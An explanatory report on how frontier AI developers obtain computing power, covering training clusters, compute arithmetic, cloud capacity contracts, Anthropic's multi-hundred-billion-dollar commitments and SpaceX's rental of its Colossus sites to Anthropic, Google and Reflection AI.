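# How frontier AI developers obtain computing power from cloud companies, rivals and affiliated firms

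## Computing power for frontier AI and the ways to obtain it

A developer is a company that trains its own frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The largest include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which acquired the developer xAI in February 2026. Training a frontier model and running it for users takes very large amounts of computing power, or compute. The industry measures compute in chips, electrical power or calculations. Most of the chips are GPUs, mainly from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own alternatives.

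A developer does not have to own the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that their parent companies own, but the parents also need those chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

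### What a training cluster is

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large chillers outside the building.

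The network matters as much as the chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a cluster so large that it spans several neighbouring buildings. Compared with the delay in exchanging data between two GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times longer between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times longer between zones and 30 times longer between buildings.

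### Training and inference

Training creates a model. The chips process a batch of data and calculate how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change to improve its predictions. They combine those results across the cluster and update the parameters. At Meta's scale, one step takes about 20 seconds, and a training run repeats it for weeks or months.

Inference is running the finished model for users. Each request is separate, so a small group of chips can answer it without exchanging data with the others. The chips' distance from the user also hardly matters. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer.

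The same chips can usually handle both training and inference, so the two compete for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024, most of the R&D share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, a source told Axios (*AI's compute wars*, 2026).

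### Why chips in one place are worth more for training

Standard training methods keep all chips synchronized. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists their assumptions: identical chips, a stable pool of hardware that rarely fails, and a fixed network with delays of a few microseconds and speeds of hundreds of gigabits per second. If one link is slow, all the other chips sit idle until the data arrives. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) reports that splitting a run between regions can make it take up to 24 times as long as it would on a single fast cluster. Cloud companies therefore usually keep each training job within one region.

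Even on a good network, one broken chip can halt a whole training run because the chips work in step. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%. They instead divide the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, so that a failed GPU stops only its own replica. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80%. Each replica stays inside one building, and only the exchange between replicas, which tolerates more delay, crosses between buildings.

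*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, goes further in reducing the need for chips to work in step. Separate groups of chips train on their own data and send pieces of the model to a central synchroniser, which does not wait for slow groups. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, some of which failed, one synchronised group spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for 16 loosely connected groups. The failures were simulated and the real experiments used only thousands of chips, so it is too early to treat scattered hardware as equal to a single cluster. Before the first gigawatt-scale site opened, Epoch AI guessed that training in one place would remain the norm for another two years, because single sites were growing fast enough.

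For a developer planning a large training run, 100,000 chips on one site are not equivalent to 10,000 chips in each of ten cities. Few companies can offer that many chips on one site, and some of them are the developer's competitors.

### How much compute a training run uses

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it performs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total is

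$$\text{total FLOP} = N \times P \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $P$ is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, $u$ is the share of that peak the chips actually achieve, and $t$ is the running time in seconds. The share $u$ is well below 1 because chips spend part of their time moving data.

Take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days:

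$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

Two of these inputs are easy to get wrong. Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The figure of $10^{15}$ is for 16-bit numbers; at 8 bits the H100 is about twice as fast, and the total doubles if the share of peak stays the same. Running time is also shorter than calendar time. If failures cut useful time to the 44% that Salpekar and colleagues calculate, 90 calendar days yield about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, compared with $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ at 80%.

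As of mid-2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The cluster in the example would need to run for about 145 days to match it. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but developers now publish little about their training. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

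### The largest clusters and the growth of supply

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed at 8-bit precision. The table lists the five largest sites in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The power figures cover only the computing equipment; cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
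|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Prometheus is the only site used solely by its owner. (Cursor makes AI coding software.) The numbers are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site's true power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. If all of Colossus 2 worked on a single run at 40% of peak, it would complete the example's $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in about six days, though operators often split a site among several jobs and customers.

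The largest amount of compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI estimates. World supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the compute chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the five largest developers together probably used less than half of what was running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

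Developers' demand is growing faster than that supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 and is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A buyer growing faster than the market has to take capacity from other buyers and pay more to get it. The hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

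### Why developers rent

A very large data center takes around two years to build, although xAI reportedly finished its first Memphis cluster in 122 days. A developer that runs short of chips this quarter can therefore only use machines that already exist.

Most developers also cannot cover the cost from their own funds. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of New Carlisle at about $35 billion. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American compute in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites economies of scale as another reason to rent, since a company that builds many data centres can build and run each one more cheaply.

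A developer needs more than money to build a data centre, because land is of little use without a large power connection, permits and equipment. Different companies already have these, so a developer can bring sites into service in parallel by dealing with several companies at once. Fluidstack, Anthropic's data-centre partner, is leasing space for Anthropic at five sites, with a combined 1,430 megawatts.

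Developers have also struggled to forecast demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $47 billion by May, and for a time the company had to limit subscribers' usage at peak hours. xAI seems to have had the opposite problem. The commentator Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suggests that demand for its Grok models fell well short of plan and left it with spare chips. A developer that overestimates demand is left with expensive hardware that loses value every year.

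Renting passes only some of that risk to the supplier, and how much depends on the contract. Under a take-or-pay contract, for instance, the developer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. A developer that rents also pays the supplier's profit margin, which can be large when chips are scarce.

### Five routes to compute

Five kinds of supplier provide compute that a developer does not own:

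- **Cloud companies** include the hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips.
- **Rivals** sometimes have spare capacity, meaning compute they do not currently need or cannot use well.
- **Suppliers with a stake** sell compute to a developer and also own some of its shares.
- **Affiliates** are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.
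- **Financing companies** borrow money, buy chips and lease them to the developer.

In the table, operating the chips means keeping them powered, cooled and in repair. The developer normally decides what software runs on them.

| Route | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who bears the risk of idle hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | The developer, for capacity it has promised to pay for; otherwise the cloud company |
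| Rival with spare capacity | The rival | The rival | The developer while it is bound to pay; the rival once the developer can cancel |
| Supplier that owns shares | The supplier | The supplier | As with a cloud company, but the supplier's shares also lose value if the developer cannot pay |
| Company with the same controlling owner | The affiliate | The affiliate, or staff the companies share | Whichever company the agreement leaves it with; without a clear agreement, the controlling owner can decide |
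| Financing company | The financing company | The developer, or a data-centre operator it hires | The developer during the lease; lenders and any guarantor if it stops paying |

Each row describes an arrangement, and one company can appear in several rows. Anthropic rents computing power from CoreWeave, from its rival SpaceX, and from Amazon and Google, which both own shares in Anthropic. It also leases Google-designed chips from AI XPV Platform, a company that exists to buy them with up to $34.5 billion of borrowed money. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. Google also provides chips to its own lab, Google DeepMind, and rents GPUs from SpaceX, in which it is a major shareholder.

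A related party is a person or company close enough to a firm to influence a deal with it, such as a director, a large shareholder or an affiliate. A cloud company that owns a large part of an AI developer may be a related party, and so may a sister company that lends the developer chips. The price in a deal between related parties may reflect more than supply and demand.

Arm's-length terms are those that two unconnected parties would agree on, each acting in its own interest. When related parties trade compute on other terms, the difference is a transfer of value from one company's shareholders to the other's.

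## Renting capacity from cloud companies

A developer that rents from a cloud company signs a capacity contract, in which the cloud company agrees to supply a set amount of compute for a set time and price. Most of these contracts are confidential, but CoreWeave has published two of its own in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with the prices and some other terms removed. These are its *Master Services Agreements* with Meta, from December 2023, and OpenAI, from May 2025. Both set general rules, and a separate order form for each purchase sets the chips, quantities, dates and price.

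### On-demand, reserved and purpose-built capacity

With on-demand rental, the customer uses machines when it wants them and pays afterwards. CoreWeave bills Meta monthly for this kind of use and can change its rates at any time. Meta can stop renting whenever it likes, but it has no guarantee that enough machines will be available when it next needs them.

Reserved capacity gives the customer exclusive use of an agreed number and type of machines for the whole term. CoreWeave, for example, cannot give those machines to anyone else, and the customer pays for them even when they are idle. A large training run practically requires a reservation, because tens of thousands of identical chips on one network are rarely available on demand.

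The biggest contracts reserve capacity that does not exist yet, so the cloud company builds or equips a data centre for one customer. IREN, a data-centre company, is installing Nvidia chips for Microsoft at four data centres in Childress, Texas. TechInformed puts that contract at about $9.7 billion over five years for 200 megawatts. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, is supplying Microsoft from a new site in Vineland, New Jersey. According to TechRadar's *Nebius and Microsoft to collaborate on multi-billion AI infrastructure agreement*, the contract is worth $17.4 billion to 2031, or $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes extra capacity. The customer gets a site that suits its needs but has to wait for construction, and the supplier has an equipped data centre with only one tenant.

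### Chips and delivery dates

Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave cannot change any technical specification in the order form without OpenAI's written consent. It can, however, replace a part with an equivalent one if the swap does not delay delivery or reduce performance or security. These terms protect a developer that has tuned its software to particular chips, while letting CoreWeave substitute parts when a component is scarce. Meta's older agreement is looser and lets CoreWeave alter or remove features of the service after making only commercially reasonable efforts to warn Meta.

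Suppliers deliver large orders in blocks, or tranches. Nebius delivered Microsoft's first tranche in November 2025 and its second in February 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). Staged delivery lets the supplier earn money before the whole site is ready and lets the customer start using the chips that have arrived.

If Nebius delivers late, it gets a grace period and can then offer Microsoft substitute capacity. If Nebius has no substitute, Microsoft can cancel that service and keep the rest of the contract, Verdict reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has a similar right for any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered. A developer that cancels saves money but still lacks the chips. The CoreWeave agreements also exclude most claims for lost revenue, so a developer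 whose model is delayed for months by late hardware would normally bear that loss itself.

A delay at one cloud company can also affect another's customers, because cloud companies rent from one another. Microsoft, for example, supplies Anthropic and rents capacity from Nebius and IREN. In late October 2026, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents was arriving later than planned.

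### Price, minimum payments and prepayment

The IREN contract costs $9.7 billion over five years for 200 megawatts, or about $9.7 million per megawatt per year, which is a rough guide to prices. A fixed price protects the developer if rents rise and the supplier if they fall. Short commitments cost more. Anthropic says in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (described in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

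Most large contracts include a take-or-pay clause, which often takes the form of a minimum spend. Anthropic must pay Google the difference if its spending falls short of the agreed total, and its Amazon contract has similar terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Over the life of such a contract:

$$\text{payment} = \max(\text{charges for actual use},\ \text{agreed minimum})$$

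A developer that uses only 60% of the capacity it has promised to pay for pays about 1.7 times the contract price for each hour it uses. In return, it gets capacity that the supplier might not otherwise build. Lenders finance a data centre more readily when a large customer has already promised to pay for its capacity. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI allows CoreWeave to reveal OpenAI's identity to lenders that finance its data centres.

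Some customers also pay part of the price in advance. Microsoft prepays 20% of each IREN tranche and gets the money back as a credit after the 24th month of service. Across the whole contract, the prepayments would total about $1.9 billion, a third of the $5.8 billion IREN agreed to pay Dell for GPUs and related equipment. Microsoft's upfront commitment to Nebius is larger, at $7 billion, and Nebius planned to use cash from the contract to pay for part of the construction.

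A customer that prepays is something like a lender. If Meta ends its agreement because CoreWeave has broken it, CoreWeave must refund the unused part of any prepaid fees. Meta's right to that refund is worth much less if CoreWeave is bankrupt at the time.

### Length and termination

Contracts with neoclouds commonly run for five to seven years. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs for ten years, until April 2036. The published versions of the two CoreWeave agreements let neither side terminate without cause, but either side can terminate if the other becomes insolvent or commits a serious breach and does not fix it in time.

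If CoreWeave terminates its contract with Meta because Meta breaches it, Meta owes all the remaining fees for the full term, minus any income CoreWeave earns from reselling the servers or renting them to someone else. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires CoreWeave to use its best efforts to find new buyers and to keep serving OpenAI during a transition period. CoreWeave redacted the sum OpenAI would owe from the public copy. OpenAI must also warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay at any point in the next four months.

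CoreWeave has little power to cut off OpenAI's service. It can suspend service for non-payment, for maintenance that both sides have agreed to, because of an event outside its control, or to obey a court, law-enforcement agency or regulator. If OpenAI uses the servers unlawfully or breaks CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave can claim compensation under the agreement but cannot terminate it. Meta has weaker protection. CoreWeave can limit Meta's service at its own discretion for emergency maintenance or network security, and a breach of the acceptable-use policy counts as a breach of the whole agreement.

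If an outside event, such as a natural disaster or a government restriction, interrupts the service, OpenAI stops paying for what it is not receiving. After 30 consecutive days of interruption, it can cancel the affected order and recover its unused prepayments.

### Security and access to the workload

OpenAI rents "bare metal" from CoreWeave, meaning physical servers on which it runs its own software. CoreWeave is responsible for the security of the buildings, hardware and network, and OpenAI for the security of what it runs on them. OpenAI can probe CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses as long as it gives CoreWeave the results. It must also report any security incident affecting CoreWeave's systems within 72 hours of learning of it.

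CoreWeave must not access, intercept or share OpenAI's data unless the law compels it to, and it must notify OpenAI first. It can collect operating statistics such as uptime, error rates and how much of the capacity is in use, but nothing that would reveal the data itself. Its contract with Meta gives it more freedom to monitor usage and lets it keep the resulting statistics for its own business purposes if they do not identify Meta. Under both contracts, CoreWeave can tell that a cluster is busy but is not entitled to know which model is training there.

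These limits protect both the developer's trade secrets and CoreWeave, since it accepts no responsibility for the content of a customer's data. They matter more when the supplier also builds AI models. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs. Even a supplier that never looks at the data knows how much capacity its rival has ordered and when that capacity will arrive.

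### Who bears the loss if demand falls or chips age

Under a firm contract, the developer bears the first loss when demand falls. If it runs out of money, the loss passes to the cloud company, which must find other customers in a weak market, and then to the cloud company's lenders. CoreWeave has passed some of this risk to Nvidia, its main chip supplier. Nvidia has agreed, until April 2032, to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers, under an order that Converge Digest values at $6.3 billion. In a slump, Nvidia might have to buy this capacity when its own sales are probably falling too.

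Who bears the risk that chips become outdated too quickly depends mainly on the length of the contract. A developer that locks in a price for five years keeps paying it even if, after two years, newer chips can do the same work for half as much. Once the contract ends, the supplier owns old chips and has to rent them out for whatever they can earn. IREN expects to receive $9.7 billion from Microsoft and spend $5.8 billion on equipment, which leaves $3.9 billion for buildings, power, staff, interest and profit. If Microsoft pays in full, IREN can recover the cost of the chips without finding a second customer, so Microsoft now bears much of the risk.

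A commitment to spend a minimum amount may be more flexible than a reservation of particular machines, because it can leave the customer room to move to newer hardware. This flexibility matters more in long contracts. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, which is a long time relative to the life of an AI chip.

### OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave

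OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. Scott's *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (2026) still gave that headline figure on 21 November 2026. There had been doubts about whether Oracle could raise enough money to build everything it had promised. Oracle raised $20 billion that month, according to Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026). It sold shares and bonds to do so, and also planned to use financing from its equipment vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

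Oracle responded to the doubts by saying that it now had all the funding it needed for the contract. It said that its campus at Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete, and that the next large campus, Shackelford, had its permits and was due to receive racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips within weeks. The funding would allow Oracle to build the sites, but it does not ensure that OpenAI can pay $60 billion a year for them. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would be left with expensive, half-used data centres.

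The CoreWeave contracts are much smaller. OpenAI signed the first in March 2025 for up to $11.9 billion and received $350 million of CoreWeave shares as part of the deal (CoreWeave, 2025). In May 2025 it added up to $4 billion of capacity, with payments running through 2029 (Ludlow, 2025, *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*). A third agreement in September 2025 added up to $6.5 billion and brought the total to about $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). These are maximum values, and the amount OpenAI must pay could be lower.

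### Meta as a cloud customer

Meta rents computing capacity even though it builds some of the world's largest data centres. In September 2025 it ordered up to $14.2 billion of capacity from CoreWeave through December 2031, with an option to expand into 2032, according to Converge Digest. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025) reports that the order gives Meta access to Nvidia's GB300 systems. CoreWeave (2026) announced that Meta signed a further deal in April 2026 for about $21 billion of capacity through December 2032, including some of the first Vera Rubin chips.

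The two orders total about $35 billion, more than one and a half times the total of OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave. The April capacity is for inference and is spread across several locations, so Meta can keep its largest single sites for training.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has published more detail about its commitments than its main rivals because it had to prepare a prospectus. In September 2026, Reuters saw a confidential draft that listed at least $518 billion of spending with six suppliers over about a decade. One of them, which Reuters calls xAI, is now part of SpaceX.

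| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | At least 111.1 | Must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | Must pay any shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to 84.5 | Largely, on 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| AMD | More than 20 | No terms reported |

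Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, and Anthropic cannot easily get out of those commitments. The SpaceX capacity is the main flexible part. According to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can also take the chips back.

A developer can sign firm contracts for the demand it is fairly sure of and cover the rest with contracts it can drop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that if the company buys too little compute, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, its revenue may not cover the bill. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. The company therefore sees about a one-in-ten chance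 that growth will be slower than the plan assumes.

Anthropic had too little computing power in 2026. Demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork took the company by surprise, and it rushed to find more capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. From July to September 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, equal to about half of its total compute and infrastructure costs for the quarter. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million, and it named the short-term compute as a main cause, along with $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations.

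Other totals for Anthropic's commitments are higher. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion in the public prospectus of 26 October, made up of $417 billion of signed deals and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total in the same prospectus at roughly $800 billion.

Much of the gap probably comes from leases. The $518 billion covers six suppliers and includes $161.2 billion of leases, all related to Broadcom equipment. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Counting all of those would add about $160 billion to the Reuters figure. Between the September draft and early November, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google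 also rose to $121.3 billion and its commitment to Microsoft to $44.9 billion.

On 2 November, Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion. This is the best figure for everything the company has signed, and it supports the higher reading of the October prospectus. It seems to leave out the $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity, which Sean identifies as extra Google chips missing from the prospectus's table of obligations. Adding them would push the total past $1 trillion. The 80% share applies only to the $518 billion.

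### Whether developers can pay

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, raises the concern that Anthropic must pay for its compute for years, while its own customers can leave at any time.

The risk looks small for the next year. Of the $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. It also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, before any money from a public share sale. That is enough to pay the year's commitments and have $61 billion left.

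The bills then grow. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. After the first year that leaves about $381 billion over three and a quarter years. In the latest quarter, compute and infrastructure cost 58% of revenue, and if that share stays the same, the revenue needed to support the commitments follows directly (in billions of dollars a year):

$$\frac{451.6 - 70.7}{3.25} \approx 117 \qquad\qquad \frac{117}{0.58} \approx 202$$

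Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, three times its current rate. Growth of roughly 50% a year would be enough to reach that average. The estimate is crude, since the company will surely buy more compute than it has signed for so far, and it could also spend a larger share of revenue on compute for a while.

Recent growth has been far faster than 50% a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of the same quarter in 2025, which is the best evidence for the argument that revenue has kept pace with the promises. But growth is slowing. Revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. Compute and infrastructure costs rose by 77% from the second quarter to the third, so revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from about $2.07 to $1.72. Some of that drop reflects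 the high price of short-term capacity and could reverse as cheaper multi-year contracts replace it. If it does not, the required growth rate will rise.

The other half of the reply is that other buyers will always want the chips. GPU rents were rising in early 2026, so a developer with too much capacity could have found many takers, but CoreWeave's agreements bar OpenAI and Meta from subletting their capacity without its consent. Demand from other buyers protects a supplier well if a single developer fails, because the supplier can rent the servers to a competitor and deduct the income from the debt. It would protect the supplier much less in a general slump, when several developers would be trying to shed capacity at once and rents would be falling for every chip.

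## Renting spare capacity from a rival AI developer

Developers order chips long before they know how many people will use their models. When demand falls short, or when a newer site takes over the training work, the owner has spare capacity that a competitor may badly need. SpaceX, the clearest case, began renting chips to Anthropic in May 2026 and signed similar contracts in June with Google and with Reflection AI, a start-up that trains its own models.

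### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

SpaceX built its first large AI site, Colossus 1, inside a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and about 300 megawatts of power. Colossus 2 is newer and larger, and in mid-2026 SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, there.

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that SpaceX's own teams had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists the problems: delays on the links to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, an ageing network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations. The newer sites use only Nvidia's more recent Blackwell chips.

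Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-mile link adds at least 80 microseconds of delay each way. Standard training methods are designed for delays of only a few microseconds. Engineers can redesign a training run to tolerate longer delays, as Meta's engineers did for its 100,000-GPU cluster.

Mixed chips cause a similar problem. If chip $i$ has speed $s_i$ and receives an amount of work $w_i$, one training step takes as long as the slowest chip needs:

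$$t_{\text{step}} = \max_i \frac{w_i}{s_i}$$

A Blackwell chip has roughly 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100 at 8-bit precision. If both get the same work, the Blackwell chip sits idle for 60% of every step. Giving it more work reduces the idle time, but engineers then also have to rebalance memory and network traffic.

All this makes Colossus 1 a poor place for one giant training run that spans several sites, but it does not explain why SpaceX didn't use the spare chips to answer Grok users' requests. Distance and mixed chips should matter little for inference, so Grok could have filled the site if it had enough users. Weak demand for Grok, which Alderson suspects, must therefore be part of the explanation. Technical trouble at Colossus 1 also cannot explain why SpaceX was renting part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic within weeks.

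SpaceX's own account leaves out the engineering trouble. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, SpaceX presents the rentals as a "dual monetization strategy", in which it earns money from its data centres through both its own AI products and outside customers. It says it has enough capacity to train and run its own models as well as serve Anthropic, and that it can move the chips back to its own projects later.

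The two accounts are compatible, since a site can be surplus both because its owner has enough compute elsewhere and because the owner could not use it well. A company selling shares has a reason to give only the first explanation, though it would face legal claims if it had misstated its capacity.

SpaceX rented a large share of its machines to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kilowatts of power per GPU. At that rate, the 325,000 GPUs Anthropic was renting under the June terms would need around 440 megawatts, a little under half of the gigawatt the two sites provided at the time.

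### The contracts

Anthropic announced the first deal on 6 May 2026. According to Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, the company took all of Colossus 1, which was to become available to it within the month, and raised the usage limits on its coding product, Claude Code. The higher limits suggest that Anthropic wanted the site at least partly for inference, which suits Colossus 1 better than training does.

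By early June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the machines online. The fee also covers ordinary processors, storage and networking. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data.

The contract then more than doubled. The two companies signed and amended several agreements between May and October, and the financial newsletter *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June and October terms. Anthropic's maximum spending with SpaceX was $84.5 billion in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September and $120.5 billion in the public version of 26 October. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November kept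 these figures, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

Google signed its contract on 5 June, a week before SpaceX completed its prospectus. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. If SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September, Google could cancel after a one-month grace period, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Google could also accept fewer than the 110,000 GPUs it had ordered, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

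SpaceX seems to have delivered the capacity. In early December, Milwaukee Sun's *Google eyes more SpaceX computing capacity, Musk says* described Google as already paying the monthly fee. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, said on 28 November that Google was interested in renting more, but he did not say how much, according to The Express Tribune's *Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

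Reflection AI has a much smaller contract. The company will pay $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

| Customer | Monthly fee | Number of GPUs | Runs until | Maximum total | First date for giving 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | May 2029 | About $45 billion | About August 2026 |
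| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | No figure reported | 2029 | $120.5 billion | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 | June 2029 | About $30 billion | After December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | No figure reported | 2029 | $6.3 billion | Similar exit clause; date not reported |

### The price of a GPU-hour

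The contracts charge a flat fee, so an hour costs the same whether a chip is busy or idle. Dividing the monthly fee by the number of GPUs and by 730, the average number of hours in a month, gives a price in dollars for Anthropic's June terms and for Google's:

$$\frac{1.25 \times 10^{9}}{325{,}000 \times 730} \approx 5.27 \qquad\qquad \frac{920 \times 10^{6}}{110{,}000 \times 730} \approx 11.46$$

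Google appears to pay more than twice as much as Anthropic, but the two contracts probably cover different hardware. Anthropic's price averages the older, mixed chips at Colossus 1 and the newer ones at Colossus 2. Google ordered its GPUs later, for delivery in the autumn, and may be getting only recent ones.

Counting H100-equivalents gives a rough correction. If Anthropic's first 220,000 GPUs were all H100s, its other 105,000 and all of Google's are Blackwell chips, and each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, then Anthropic paid about $3.55 per H100-equivalent hour and Google pays about $4.58. This narrows the gap from 117% to 29%. The true figures could differ a good deal, since some of the chips at Colossus 1 are newer than the H100 and the mix of chips in Google's order is a guess.

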